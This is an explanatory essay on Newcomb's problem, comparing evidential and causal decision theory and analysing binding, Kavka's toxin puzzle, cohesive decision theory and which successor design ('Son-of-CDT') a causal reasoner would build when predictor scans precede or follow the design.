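# Successor agents and Newcomb-like problems that are already underway

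## Newcomb's problem and the moment at which it begins

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure of the outcome. A predictor with an excellent record forecasts which of two options someone will take, and the forecast determines the size of the prize before the person chooses. Philosophers have disagreed since 1969 about which option a rational agent takes. A newer part of the dispute concerns agents that can modify themselves or build another agent to choose in their place. For these agents, much depends on when the predictor gathers its evidence. An agent that reasons only about what its acts cause will want a successor that does well with predictors that have not yet gathered their evidence, but it apparently has no such preference about predictors that already have.

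### Two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it. In the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent stands before a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor, who has since left, put the million in the opaque box if and only if he expected her to one-box. His forecasts have been right 99% of the time.

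| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People who one-box nearly always leave with a million dollars and people who two-box nearly always leave with a thousand, which looks like a reason to one-box. The argument for two-boxing is that the opaque box is already either full or empty, and in each column of the table two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Decision theorists say that an option *dominates* another when, as here, it does better whatever the state of the world.

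Martin Gardner's 1974 column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* printed Nozick's comments on letters from *Scientific American* readers. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favored one-boxing and 37 favored two-boxing. Many of the one-boxers thought that two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick thought this dismissed two-boxers too easily, because someone who accepts the dominance argument fully expects to go home with $1,000 and still holds that taking both boxes is best.

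### Two theories and their sums

Each of the two camps now has a theory. Under either theory, an agent calculates a total for each act by weighting the payoff in each possible state of the world by a probability and adding the results, then chooses the act with the largest total. The theories differ in which probability they use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each state by its probability conditional on the act:

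EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

Here P(s | a) is the probability of state s given that the agent does a, and U(a, s) is the worth of doing a in that state. The agent in effect asks which act she would be gladdest to learn that she had taken. With a 99% predictor, and with dollars standing in for worth, the sums are:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

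So she one-boxes, and by a wide margin.

Causal decision theory (CDT) has several formulations. The simplest to compare is David Lewis's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives it:

EU(a) = Σ P(K) · U(a, K)

Each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She has no influence over which K is true, and so its probability carries no condition on the act. That missing condition is the whole difference between the formulas. (Other versions use the probability that a state *would* obtain if the agent *were* to act in a certain way, or a causal diagram in which only what lies downstream of the act may vary. In Newcomb's problem they all agree.)

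For the agent before the boxes there are two hypotheses that matter, full and empty. Write p for her probability that the opaque box is full:

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing wins by $1,000 whatever p is. If she knows that she reasons this way and knows how good the predictor is, her p will be about 0.01, and she will expect $11,000 from two-boxing, the same figure that EDT gives. The theories differ only about what she would have earned by leaving the thousand behind, which is $990,000 by the evidential calculation and $10,000 by the causal one.

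In Gardner, Nozick defended the formula that leaves its followers poor by describing a case in which conditional probabilities lead to a silly choice. A man does not know which of two others was his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in the mid-thirties and also inclines its bearers towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because that choice would be evidence that he lacks the gene, even though it cannot change who his father was. Nozick concluded that a change in one's estimate of a state counts in an act's favour only if the act influences that state. Some defenders of EDT have answers to cases like this one, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the best-known refinements, by Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey, produce a version of EDT that also two-boxes.

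### A twin in place of the predictor

These sums do not require a superhuman predictor. Suppose an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. They know they reason alike, and neither can affect what the other does. This is the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player's payoffs match those in the table above, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box.

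Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same problem. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each gets a million if and only if the other prisoner leaves the thousand. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by making a replica of the agent, putting it in a replica of her predicament, and watching what it does. A fellow prisoner is the most readily available sort of replica. Lewis would take the thousand in both cases, however alike the players might be, and he observed that anyone who would cooperate with a twin but two-box before a predictor, or the reverse, is giving different answers to the same question.

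He also showed that the predictor need only be barely better than chance. With these payoffs, the evidential sum is higher for one-boxing as soon as the average reliability of the forecast exceeds 0.5005. An imperfect replica is therefore good enough, so ordinary people who think somewhat alike can be in a Newcomb problem with one another. A *Newcomb-like problem* is any choice whose payoff depends on something that is correlated with the choice but not caused by it. A prediction is the usual example.

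### Scan, filling and choice

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the million is already in the box, or already absent, while the agent deliberates. Lewis also considered this timing inessential, as long as the forecast is causally independent of the choice. Making the forecast early is a good way to secure that independence, but the forecast could come at the same moment as the choice, or afterwards, and the problem would be unchanged.

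If the timing of the forecast can vary so much, when does a Newcomb problem begin? Nozick's 1974 retelling helps because it has more steps than most. The predictor, a graduate student from another planet who is checking a theory of human psychology, first measures the state of people's brains. He then makes his prediction and either puts the million in the box or does not. The person chooses only after that. The website Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* has a similar gap between observation and choice. Its predictor could have looked at the agent's brain a few hours before the decision, and its diagram runs from the agent's mind at 7am to her decision at 8am.

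Newcomb's problem involves three events. In the *scan*, the predictor gathers the information he uses to make his prediction. In the *filling*, he either puts the million in the opaque box or leaves it out. In the *choice*, the agent takes one box or both. Suppose these happen on Monday, Wednesday and Friday of the same week. Most descriptions of the problem treat the scan and the filling as one event, which is harmless if the agent has nothing to decide before Friday. The distinction matters if she can change how she makes decisions on Tuesday, after the scan but before the filling.

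Nothing the agent does to herself on Tuesday can affect whether the predictor puts the million in the box, even though the money is still in his safe. Her state on Monday shapes his record of her, he bases his forecast on that record, and the forecast determines whether he fills the box. When he consults his notes on Wednesday, they will describe her as she was on Monday. She can seem to be still in time because the dominance argument relies on the box being already full or already empty, and on Tuesday the predictor has not yet touched it.

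Whether the agent can still affect the money depends on when the predictor gets his information, not on when he fills the box. Two cases show this, and in both the box stays empty until after the choice. In the first, the predictor scans the agent on Monday, is slow with his calculations, and fills the box on Saturday according to what Monday's scan implied. By Lewis's criterion this is still Newcomb's problem, and a causal reasoner still two-boxes. The second is one of the possibilities in Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (2001), in which the predictor waits to see which boxes the agent takes and then fills the opaque one accordingly. If the agent knows that the predictor is doing this, the puzzle disappears. As Yudkowsky notes in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), any decision theorist would then take only the opaque box, since doing so brings the million.

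Yudkowsky imagines people who can make resolutions they are certain to keep. If a causal reasoner with this ability resolves to one-box before the predictor examines them, they can expect the resolution to *cause* the box to be full. A resolution made after the examination cannot affect what is in the box. (The philosopher Simon Burgess divides the problem into two stages at the same point.) Some of the letter-writers in Gardner reasoned similarly. They would try to settle on one box if the prediction was still to come when they began to think about the problem, so that the predictor could take their decision into account, and would take both boxes if he had already made it.

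One complication is that a predictor may measure the agent more than once. If he takes new measurements on Wednesday morning and relies on them, the scan lasts until then and Tuesday's reforms will show up in it. A harder complication is that a good predictor may foresee the reforms. Monday's measurements may reveal that the agent is going to turn herself into a one-boxer on Tuesday, in which case he will correctly predict one-boxing and fill the box. But he fills it because of her condition on Monday, including whatever in her was going to lead to the change. The change itself, like Friday's choice, is correlated with a full box but comes too late to affect the contents.

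The twin Prisoner's Dilemma has no literal scan. But if the twin is a copy, the copying records the agent's state at a certain moment, as a scan would, and later changes to the original don't affect the copy.

### Parents and children

On Tuesday, the agent decides what sort of agent will face the boxes on Friday. She might rewrite her own way of deciding, or she might build a new agent with whatever way of deciding she likes and send it in her place. The *successor* is whichever agent acts after this design choice, whether it is the altered original or the new one. In both cases, it is convenient to call the earlier agent the parent and the successor the child.

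Rewriting oneself and building a new machine can be treated alike here if the parent cares about the child's winnings exactly as she would about her own, and the child cannot undo its design before Friday. The design then matters to the parent only through the act it will lead to and whatever else it causes, and these are the same for a rewritten self and a new machine that decides in the same way. People tend to feel differently about changing themselves and about having offspring, but that difference does not affect the comparison. Whether the agent of Friday is still the same person as the agent of Monday is a fair question in metaphysics, but neither formula has a term for it.

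The new machine is no safer from the predictor, even though it did not exist when he scanned its parent on Monday. The parent's condition that day can reveal what she will build as well as how she will change, so a predictor good enough to forecast an altered agent from measurements of the old one also has the means to forecast a child from measurements of its parent. The only assumption required is that he is reliable about whichever agent turns up on Friday.

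A Newcomb-like problem is *underway* for a successor if the predictor's scan took place before the successor was designed. The same problem can therefore be underway for one successor and not for another. If the scan takes place on Monday, the problem is underway for a successor designed on Tuesday, but not for one that the parent finished on Sunday, which existed in time to have its own brain scanned. It doesn't matter when the predictor fills the box, so the problem is underway for the successor designed on Tuesday even if the box is not filled until Wednesday.

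A causal reasoner who designs a child on Sunday has a clear motive to make it one-box, because the predictor will examine the design and a one-boxing design causes the box to be full. By Tuesday that motive is gone, because the predictor has already studied the parent. Parents who build one-boxers will still mostly find that their children come home with a million, while those who build two-boxers will mostly find that theirs come home with a thousand. But the design can no longer affect what is in the box, and the child will make the choice. What reason does the parent have to make the child one-box?

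## Binding oneself before the predictor looks, 1978 to 2010

An agent who can still act before the scan is in an easier position than one who cannot. An argument about money led philosophers who disagree about almost everything else in Newcomb's problem to agree that she should bind herself to one-boxing. *Binding* means fixing a later choice now, so that one cannot reconsider it when the time comes.

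### Riches for the irrational

One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, gave what became the standard reply. If someone predicts behavior very well and pays generously for predicted irrationality, then irrational people will do well. On this view, two-boxers leave with a thousand dollars because the predictor reserved the million for people who reason badly. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, preferred the word "pre-rewarded", since no two-boxer thinks that the irrational choice causes the reward.

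Lewis hoped that one-boxers could accept this reply as common ground, but he concluded that they need not. Suppose the predictor announces that from now on he will leave a million dollars only for the choice that EDT counts as irrational. If people believe him, making that choice is now evidence of a million dollars, so EDT counts it as rational, which contradicts the supposition. An evidential reasoner can therefore deny that anyone could richly pre-reward irrationality, except by surprise. Lewis called the dispute a standoff.

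Gibbard and Harper also had a case in which the taunt applies to EDT. Meacham (2010) retells it in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees what is in them before she chooses. Her choice is then no longer evidence about the contents, so she takes both boxes under EDT as well as CDT. The predictor foresees this, so followers of either theory usually find only the thousand. People who would take just the first box whatever they saw in it usually find a million there.

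Both replies are consistent with the claim that an agent does better if the predictor expects her to one-box. If she can become someone the predictor expects to one-box before it scans her, CDT should apply to the choice of whether to do so. In a 1982 passage that Meacham quotes, Brian Skyrms observed that choosing a decision method for a sequence of problems is itself a decision problem, to which one can apply the rules of rational decision. He called the sequence a "world" and noted that in some worlds a rule will recommend adopting a conflicting rule. In a world that consists of one Newcomb problem, with the scan still to come, CDT recommends adopting a one-boxing rule.

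### The toxin

Can a person who expects to see no reason to one-box on Friday make herself, the Sunday before, into someone who will? Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) raised the same difficulty without a predictor. An eccentric billionaire puts a vial of toxin in front of you. Drinking it would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. If you have the intention at midnight, you will be paid hours before the time to drink, and you may then change your mind and keep the money.

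You stand to gain a million dollars by forming the intention. By the afternoon you have either been paid or not, and drinking can only bring you a day of pain. Kavka concluded that a rational person could not collect the money, because she knows at midnight that she will have no reason to drink. She therefore expects not to drink, and she cannot intend to do what she expects not to do.

Midnight in the toxin puzzle corresponds to the scan in Newcomb's problem, the payment to the filling of the box, and the afternoon to the choice. The two cases differ in that the billionaire pays for an intention and doesn't care whether the agent acts on it, while Newcomb's predictor wants to know what the agent will do.

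Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, thought that a rational person could form the intention to drink the toxin and should then drink it. He started from the aim that one's life go as well as possible. As MacIntosh (2022) lays out the argument, the correct way to deliberate is whichever way best serves that aim if one follows it, and that need not mean testing each act separately against the aim. Gauthier agreed with Kavka that one can rationally intend an act only if one can expect that doing it will be rational, but he judged the act as part of a plan. His test was whether carrying out the intention would leave one worse off than if one had never formed it. Someone who drinks the toxin gets a million dollars and a bad day, which is better than getting neither, so she should drink. Someone whose threat of costly revenge has failed should not carry it out, because she would end up worse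 off than if she had never made the threat.

Gauthier's test gives different answers for Newcomb's problem before and after the scan, at least if one reads "worse off than if she had never formed it" causally. If an agent resolves on Sunday, before the scan, to one-box and does so on Friday, she will probably leave with a million, whereas without the resolution she would probably have left with a thousand. If she makes the same resolution on Tuesday, after the scan, keeping it leaves her a thousand worse off, because the opaque box would have held the same amount anyway. So she should not act on the Tuesday resolution, and by Gauthier's principles she should not have formed it.

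In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy denies that a good reason to form an intention is also a good reason to act on it. Levy rejects both Gauthier's argument and another that treats the intention as a promise to oneself. An agent who can bind herself to one-boxing does not have to settle this dispute first, because she will have no decision left to make on Friday.

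### Burgess's two stages

Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divided Newcomb's problem into two stages, separated by the scan. The first stage lasts until the predictor has gathered all the information he will use. Burgess advises an agent in the first stage to commit to one-boxing, and an agent in the second to two-box.

Burgess's case for two-boxing in the second stage rests on what he called a common cause. The agent's condition at the time of the scan causes both the prediction and her later choice, and the choice has no effect on the prediction. Burgess granted that people who one-box can expect to do well. But EDT's expected value of $990,000 for one-boxing relies on evidence the agent would have only if she one-boxed, which is hypothetical while she is still deliberating. He wanted her to calculate with the evidence she actually has, using the same probability of a full box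 for both options. Two-boxing then has an expected payoff $1,000 higher, which agrees with the dominance argument.

In the first stage, she can affect whether the million is in the box, because the predictor is still learning about her. If she commits to one-boxing, he will learn that too.

Burgess saw no conflict between the two pieces of advice because the player can affect different things in each stage. According to an older version of Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's paradox*, she can determine in the first stage whether the million is in the opaque box, and in the second only whether she gets the thousand in the other. Burgess added that he was not telling people to commit to one box and then change their minds. If someone resolved on Sunday to one-box but privately planned to reconsider on Friday, a good predictor would detect that plan when it scanned her. The commitment has to be what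 Burgess's subtitle calls an "unqualified resolution", made with no intention of wavering. In his view, people who reach the second stage without one have failed to prepare. He also thought that we are all in the first stage now.

On Friday, the agent who made her resolution in time is standing in front of the boxes, now in the second stage. Johnson (2025), in *Newcomb's Paradox*, quotes Burgess's summary, which ends "if you are in the second stage you should two-box". This raises the question of whether she should follow that advice or keep her resolution.

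Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, suggested an answer by comparing Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle. He held that both show how one can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. On Sunday the agent has an excellent reason to become someone who will leave the thousand behind on Friday, even though she will have no reason to leave it behind when Friday comes. This makes the two pieces of advice consistent, but it brings in Kavka's difficulty. If she can see on Sunday that she will have no reason to one-box on Friday, it is hard to see how she can resolve to do it without qualification. Burgess's advice suits people who can keep a resolution without reconsidering their reasons, but others will need an external constraint to hold them to it.

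### The price of a binding device

Suppose someone sells a device that will make its owner take only the opaque box on Friday, whatever she thinks by then. The predictor is 99% accurate whether or not someone has the device. A causal reasoner knows that without it she will two-box. How much is the device worth to her?

If she buys the device on Sunday, the predictor will examine a one-boxer, and she can expect $990,000. If she doesn't, he will examine a two-boxer, and she can expect $11,000. On Tuesday the device cannot affect what the predictor does, so her probability p that the opaque box is or will be full is the same whether she buys or not.

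| | With the device | Without it | Value of the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |
| After the scan | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | −$1,000 |

On Sunday she would pay up to $979,000 for the device, but on Tuesday she would pay up to $1,000 to avoid having it fitted.

Sunday's figures are the same as the ones EDT gives for the choice itself on Friday. The two theories agree on Sunday because the device can still affect the prediction, so buying it causes what it indicates. If the predictor is right with probability r, the device is worth (2r − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000 before the scan. This is positive when r is above 0.5005, the threshold Lewis found for one-boxing by the evidential sum. After the scan, the device costs her $1,000 however accurate the predictor is.

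She may not know whether the scan has taken place. If she assigns probability q to the scan still being ahead, the device is worth q × $979,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000, which is positive when q exceeds 1/980. A causal reasoner should therefore bind herself even if she thinks there is only a slim chance that she is in time.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so, but he does not think an agent can rationally *decide* to one-box. In his view, someone who has bound herself decides nothing when she reaches the boxes and carries out the plan like an automaton. Two-boxers can therefore recommend binding before the prediction and still hold that an agent who chooses afterwards should take both boxes.

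The agreement is about agents who know they will face Newcomb's problem. According to Schwarz, Wolfgang Spohn went further in 2011 and recommended binding oneself to one-box even if one never expects to meet a predictor. Schwarz objects with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon predicts what you would do in the original problem, and puts a million in the opaque box if you would two-box and nothing if you would one-box. You may now take the opaque box or both. Everyone should take both, but people who have committed themselves to one-boxing in the original problem will usually find only the thousand. If the demon is also 99% accurate, the commitment costs them $980,000, almost exactly what it would have gained them in Newcomb's problem. Whether to bind oneself in advance then depends on which situation one is more likely to meet. A reader of Schwarz's post replied that people are often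 in something like Newcomb's problem, since others judge their character before deciding whether to trust them, and that they rarely meet anything like the Revenge. That seems right about ordinary life, though it is a claim about how often such situations arise, not about what rationality requires.

### Acting as one would have bound oneself

Binding can help even when nobody is making predictions. Meacham takes an example from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time at ever shorter intervals. She likes apple, but God will expel her from Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces. No single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she has a reason to take each one. She takes them all and loses Eden. If she could bind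 herself, she would settle on some large finite number of pieces. Arntzenius and his colleagues concluded that Eve's reasoning is not at fault and that she merely lacks the useful ability to bind herself.

Meacham calls the general form of this defense the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He treats binding as having extra options, not extra willpower. An agent who can bind herself can pick a *strategy*, a rule that assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, and directly get the outcome she would have reached by following it.

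Meacham then makes Skyrms's idea exact. He uses a decision theory to rank all the strategies an agent could follow from some moment on, given the agent's beliefs and values at that moment. The theory *recommends itself* if the strategy its own followers would carry out is among the best. Meacham excludes agents who expect to forget things, change their values or stray from the theory, because the theory isn't to blame for their problems. Even with these exclusions, EDT fails to recommend itself when the boxes are transparent, and CDT fails in the case of the apple. CDT also fails in Newcomb's problem when the scan is still ahead, since by the sums above a one-boxing strategy is worth $979,000 more on Sunday than what a causal reasoner will actually do. These failures disappear if agents can bind themselves.

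Binding doesn't help a causal reasoner if the predictor made his prediction before she was born. As Meacham points out, nothing she does can influence the prediction, so she takes both boxes and gets only a thousand dollars. An evidential reasoner facing transparent boxes can still bind herself before she sees what is in them. Anyone who accepts the Binding Principle should therefore think that the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument still works against CDT but no longer against EDT.

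Meacham himself rejects the principle. An agent with a binding device has options that an agent without one lacks, so the two face different problems, and it is little comfort to Eve that she would have done well in the other one. It might be unfair to blame a theory for a disaster that no theory could avoid without binding. But some rules do avoid it, and Meacham constructs one, which he calls *cohesive decision theory*. It has the agent act as she would have bound herself to act if she had been able to:

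CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

Here CS is a strategy, w is a way the world might turn out, iu(w) is how much the agent initially valued w, and ic(w : CS) is her initial degree of belief in w, supposing she follows CS. Meacham leaves open whether to read this supposition evidentially or causally, so the theory comes in two versions. The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and does what it prescribes for her situation. What she learns later can change what she does, because a strategy may prescribe different acts for different beliefs, but it does not change which strategy is best.

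A follower of Meacham's rule behaves as if she had prepared, without needing a device or an earlier resolution, whereas Burgess's unprepared player has missed her chance. Meacham admits that the rule has odd results of its own. An agent who follows the evidential version leaves behind a thousand dollars she can see when the boxes are transparent. Under the rule, an alcoholic should also go to a bar where she will probably drink, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober.

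A rule that relies on "initial" beliefs has to specify which beliefs count as initial. Meacham considers using the first beliefs the agent ever had, but finds it arbitrary to favor them over, say, her last. He prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence. He also mentions another suggestion, which is to use the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in her situation. The choice can matter even to an evidential reasoner. Meacham notes that if she came into existence already knowing what was in the boxes, she would take both, even if she could bind herself.

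In the causal version, the agent ranks strategies by asking what binding herself to each one would cause, so the imagined binding needs a date as well as a set of beliefs. If she imagines binding herself on Sunday, that can influence Monday's scan, but a binding on Tuesday cannot, however little she is supposed to know at the time. Beliefs free of all evidence have no date, so they cannot settle which day to use. If the date is the first day of her life, a person whose predictor finished his work before she was born will still take both boxes. So will a machine that its parent designs on Tuesday, after a scan on Monday.

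## What a causal reasoner would build as its successor

A causal reasoner has a reason worth $979,000 to make her successor one-box before the scan, and a reason worth $1,000 to make it two-box afterward. If several predictors try to predict the successor's choices, she may have both reasons at once, because some gathered their information before she designed it and others will do so later, and a single design has to deal with them all. The decision procedure a CDT agent would give its successor is usually called *Son-of-CDT*. People argued mostly in comment threads on online forums about whether a parent who cares only about money would build a successor that does badly with the earlier predictors.

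### Choosing a design at 7am

Arbital tells the story by the clock. An agent starts life following CDT, and at 7am she gains the ability to rewrite her own code. From then on she is choosing a successor whether or not she touches the code, since leaving it alone means that another CDT agent will act in her place at 9am. CDT has no separate rule for acts by which an agent changes herself, so she can score designs with the same formula that she would use for boxes:

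EU(D) = Σ P(K) · U(D, K)

D is a design for the successor. As before, each K is a full hypothesis about how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does now, at 7am.

If a predictor examined her at 6am, what he wrote down is part of K. She may not know what he wrote, but she must use the same probabilities for it whichever design she is scoring. If a predictor will examine the successor at 8am, what he writes down will depend on what she builds, so K includes only how he would respond to each design.

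For any single predictor, the calculation is the same as for the binding device. If the winnings from different problems add up, and the successor can tell when each scan took place, the parent can settle each problem separately. Her best design two-boxes when the scan came before 7am and one-boxes when it came afterwards, as long as the predictor is at least slightly better than chance.

Few people dispute the advice about later scans, which is the commitment that Schwarz called uncontroversial. The dispute is about the earlier ones.

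The parent doesn't need to list the problems her successor will meet. Arbital points out that a general rule covers even Newcomb's problem. For scans made after the design, the rule is *functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend. An FDT agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or models that procedure. A predictor who studies the successor at 8am is modelling its procedure, so the successor treats his forecast as depending on its choice. For earlier scans, the parent leaves CDT in place. Arbital, which uses "logical decision theory" (LDT) for FDT and its relatives, sums up the result as "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am". The moment of design becomes a *cut-off time* between the predictions that the successor treats as fixed and those that it treats as depending on its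 choice.

The cut-off is causal, and the clock time is only shorthand for it. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, a shorter page on the same site, describes the successor as acting as if, among everything logically correlated with its acts, it controlled only the things causally downstream of its creation. Suppose that someone saved a backup of the parent's code at 6am. At 8am a predictor ignores the successor and uses the backup to work out what the parent would have built. Although the predictor does this after 7am, nothing the parent did at 7am could have changed the backup, so son-of-CDT two-boxes, just as it would if the predictor had scanned the parent at 6am.

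The same line runs through the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. In Arbital's version someone clones the agent, and she and the clone then play for their own separate gain. If the cloning took place after 7am, it copied the successor's design along with everything else. A cooperating design therefore causes two players to cooperate, for a million dollars each under the payoffs used earlier, while a defecting design causes two to defect, for a thousand each. The successor should cooperate. (This assumes that neither player can tell which is the clone. If they could, the parent would do better with a design that cooperates when it is the clone and defects when it is the original.)

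If the cloning took place at 6am, the parent's rewrite of herself at 7am cannot causally affect the clone. The clone also gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7am, reasons as the parent does, and installs the same procedure. When the two play, both defect, even though each knows that the other is identical.

### One scan at 6am and one at 8am

Suppose two predictors, each right 99% of the time, each offer the successor a Newcomb problem with the usual sums. The first examines the parent at 6am and uses what he finds to predict what she will build and how it will choose. The second examines the successor at 8am. The successor makes both choices at 9am and knows when each predictor looked.

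As Arbital stresses, the 6am predictor foresees the rewriting, so both predictors expect to face the same 9am procedure. The parent treats their forecasts differently only because her design can cause the later forecast but not the 6am one.

Four designs are possible if one looks only at what the successor does in the two problems. It might always two-box or always one-box. It might one-box only on the 8am scan, which one can call the split design, or it might do the reverse. With p standing for the parent's probability that the 6am predictor's box is full, the causal values of the three serious candidates are:

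Always two-box: (p × $1,000,000 + $1,000) + $11,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $12,000

Split design: (p × $1,000,000 + $1,000) + $990,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $991,000

Always one-box: p × $1,000,000 + $990,000

The parent builds the split design. It beats constant two-boxing by $979,000, all of which comes from the 8am problem, and it beats constant one-boxing by the $1,000 that the successor gains in the 6am problem.

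The designs rank differently by the winnings that go with each. If both forecasts are 99% reliable about whatever the parent builds, a successor can expect $990,000 from each problem in which it one-boxes and $11,000 from each in which it two-boxes.

| Design | Value to a causal parent | Expected takings, given accurate prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Always two-box | p × $1,000,000 + $12,000 | $22,000 |
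| One-box only on the 8am scan | p × $1,000,000 + $991,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Always one-box | p × $1,000,000 + $990,000 | $1,980,000 |
| One-box only on the 6am scan | p × $1,000,000 + $11,000 | $1,001,000 |

Nobody would recommend the design in the bottom row, but successors built that way take home as much on average as those with the split design. A causal parent still values it at $980,000 less, because its million would come from the 6am predictor, and her choice of design cannot affect what he does.

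Her estimate of p doesn't affect which design she prefers. If she is fairly sure that she will build the split design, and knows how accurate the 6am predictor is, she puts p at about 0.01. The split design is then worth $1,001,000 to her, which agrees with the table, and constant one-boxing is worth $1,000,000. If she has instead nearly decided to build a constant one-boxer, she should think the 6am box is almost certainly full. That raises p to 0.99, which makes constant one-boxing worth $1,980,000 and the split design worth $1,981,000. Both designs are worth more to her as she comes closer to building the constant one-boxer, but the split design is always worth exactly $1,000 more than the other.

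### Why later generations keep the same cut-off time

A causal reasoner who can't rewrite herself might still hire someone to make her one-box. Arbital imagines a CDT agent who, before the predictor arrives, pays an assistant to threaten to shoot her if she takes the thousand dollars. Once the predictor has scanned her, she would pay $100 to send the assistant away, because she still reasons causally and the threat now only keeps her from taking the thousand dollars. She would do this even if she believed the predictor had foreseen it and left the opaque box empty.

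A rewritten successor does not have this conflict with its parent. It one-boxes on the 8am scan because its own procedure recommends it, so it would pay nothing to escape. If the successor can also rewrite itself or build something new, would it do what its parent did and set a new cutoff at the time of that redesign?

Suppose the successor can build a grandchild at 9am, and the grandchild will face both boxes at 10am. The 8am predictor has examined the successor and forecast what the grandchild will do. If the grandchild treats 9am as its cut-off time, it will two-box on the 8am predictor's problem, because that scan came before the cut-off. The 8am predictor will have predicted this and will almost certainly have left his box empty.

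The original parent can work this out at 7am. A successor that will move the cut-off to 9am is worth only $11,000 to her in the 8am problem, because the predictor will find that plan when he examines the successor. A successor that will keep the cut-off at 7am is worth $990,000. Both figures are causal, since the 8am scan is still to come and her choice of successor affects what the predictor finds. The difference is $979,000, which gives her as much reason to build a successor that will leave the cut-off alone as she had to build one that would one-box.

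When the successor builds its own successor at 9am, it keeps the 7am cutoff. It treats the 8am forecast as dependent on what its procedure decides, including what it builds at 9am. It therefore expects $990,000 from a grandchild that one-boxes on the 8am scan and $11,000 from one that two-boxes. Like its parent, it treats the 6am forecast as fixed, so moving the cutoff earlier than 7am would only lose the $1,000 that the grandchild would otherwise collect. The same reasoning applies to the grandchild's descendants. According to the shorter Arbital page, every later agent has the same cutoff, which is the moment the CDT agent first wrote code.

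The passage of time therefore doesn't change how successors treat the 6am problem. If the box stays shut for a century and a remote descendant opens it, that descendant will still take both boxes, and a predictor who could foresee the whole line of successors at 6am will have left the opaque box empty.

An agent that keeps using CDT has no permanent line between old and new scans, because "now" moves with the clock and each scan becomes old as soon as it is over. Delaying the rewrite can therefore cost her money. If the parent waits until 9am to rewrite herself, both scans will be over, so she will build a constant two-boxer and can expect $22,000. If she knew the predictor's schedule, she could safely wait until one minute before eight, but if an unexpected scan came before the rewrite, her successor would two-box on it. If rewriting takes little effort and there are predictors around, a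 CDT agent should do it at the first opportunity.

### Would a parent not build the richer successor?

One might object that a causal reasoner will build a constant one-boxer. She picks the available option that brings about the most of whatever she wants, and parents who build constant one-boxers end up with nearly twice as much money as parents who choose the split design. The objector can admit that a CDT agent would never one-box on an old scan herself, or promise to, but may still argue that designing a successor is a separate act, whose consequences include everything the successor goes on to win.

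A causal reasoner's calculation does include everything the successor wins because of the design. The constant one-boxer's expected takings exceed those of the split design by $979,000. It gains $980,000 because it finds the 6am predictor's box full 99% of the time instead of 1%, and it loses the $1,000 it forgoes in the 6am problem. The objection succeeds only if the design causes the $980,000 gain. But the predictor had finished examining the parent an hour before she designed anything, and the contents of his box depend on what he found. Parents who build constant one-boxers were already going to build them at 6am, and the predictor rewarded them for that. The objector weights the contents of the box by their probability conditional on the design, which is the evidential formula, not the one a causal reasoner uses.

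Suppose a friend who wants the causal parent to be rich looked into the 6am predictor's box at 6:30. Whatever he saw, he hopes she will build the split design. If the box holds $1,000,000, that design will get $1,001,000 from the problem instead of $1,000,000, and if the box is empty, it will get $1,000 instead of $0. A causal reasoner would agree with him. The winnings of constant one-boxers may be grounds for criticizing CDT, but they are no reason to expect a CDT agent to build something else.

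A related objection is that at 7am the parent is choosing a procedure rather than choosing between boxes, so she has no motive to complicate a plain rule to one-box with an exception for predictors who looked before 7am. The plain rule is simpler, and its owners do better. But the exception makes the successor take the transparent box in the 6am problem, which gains $1,000 and, by her calculation, loses nothing.

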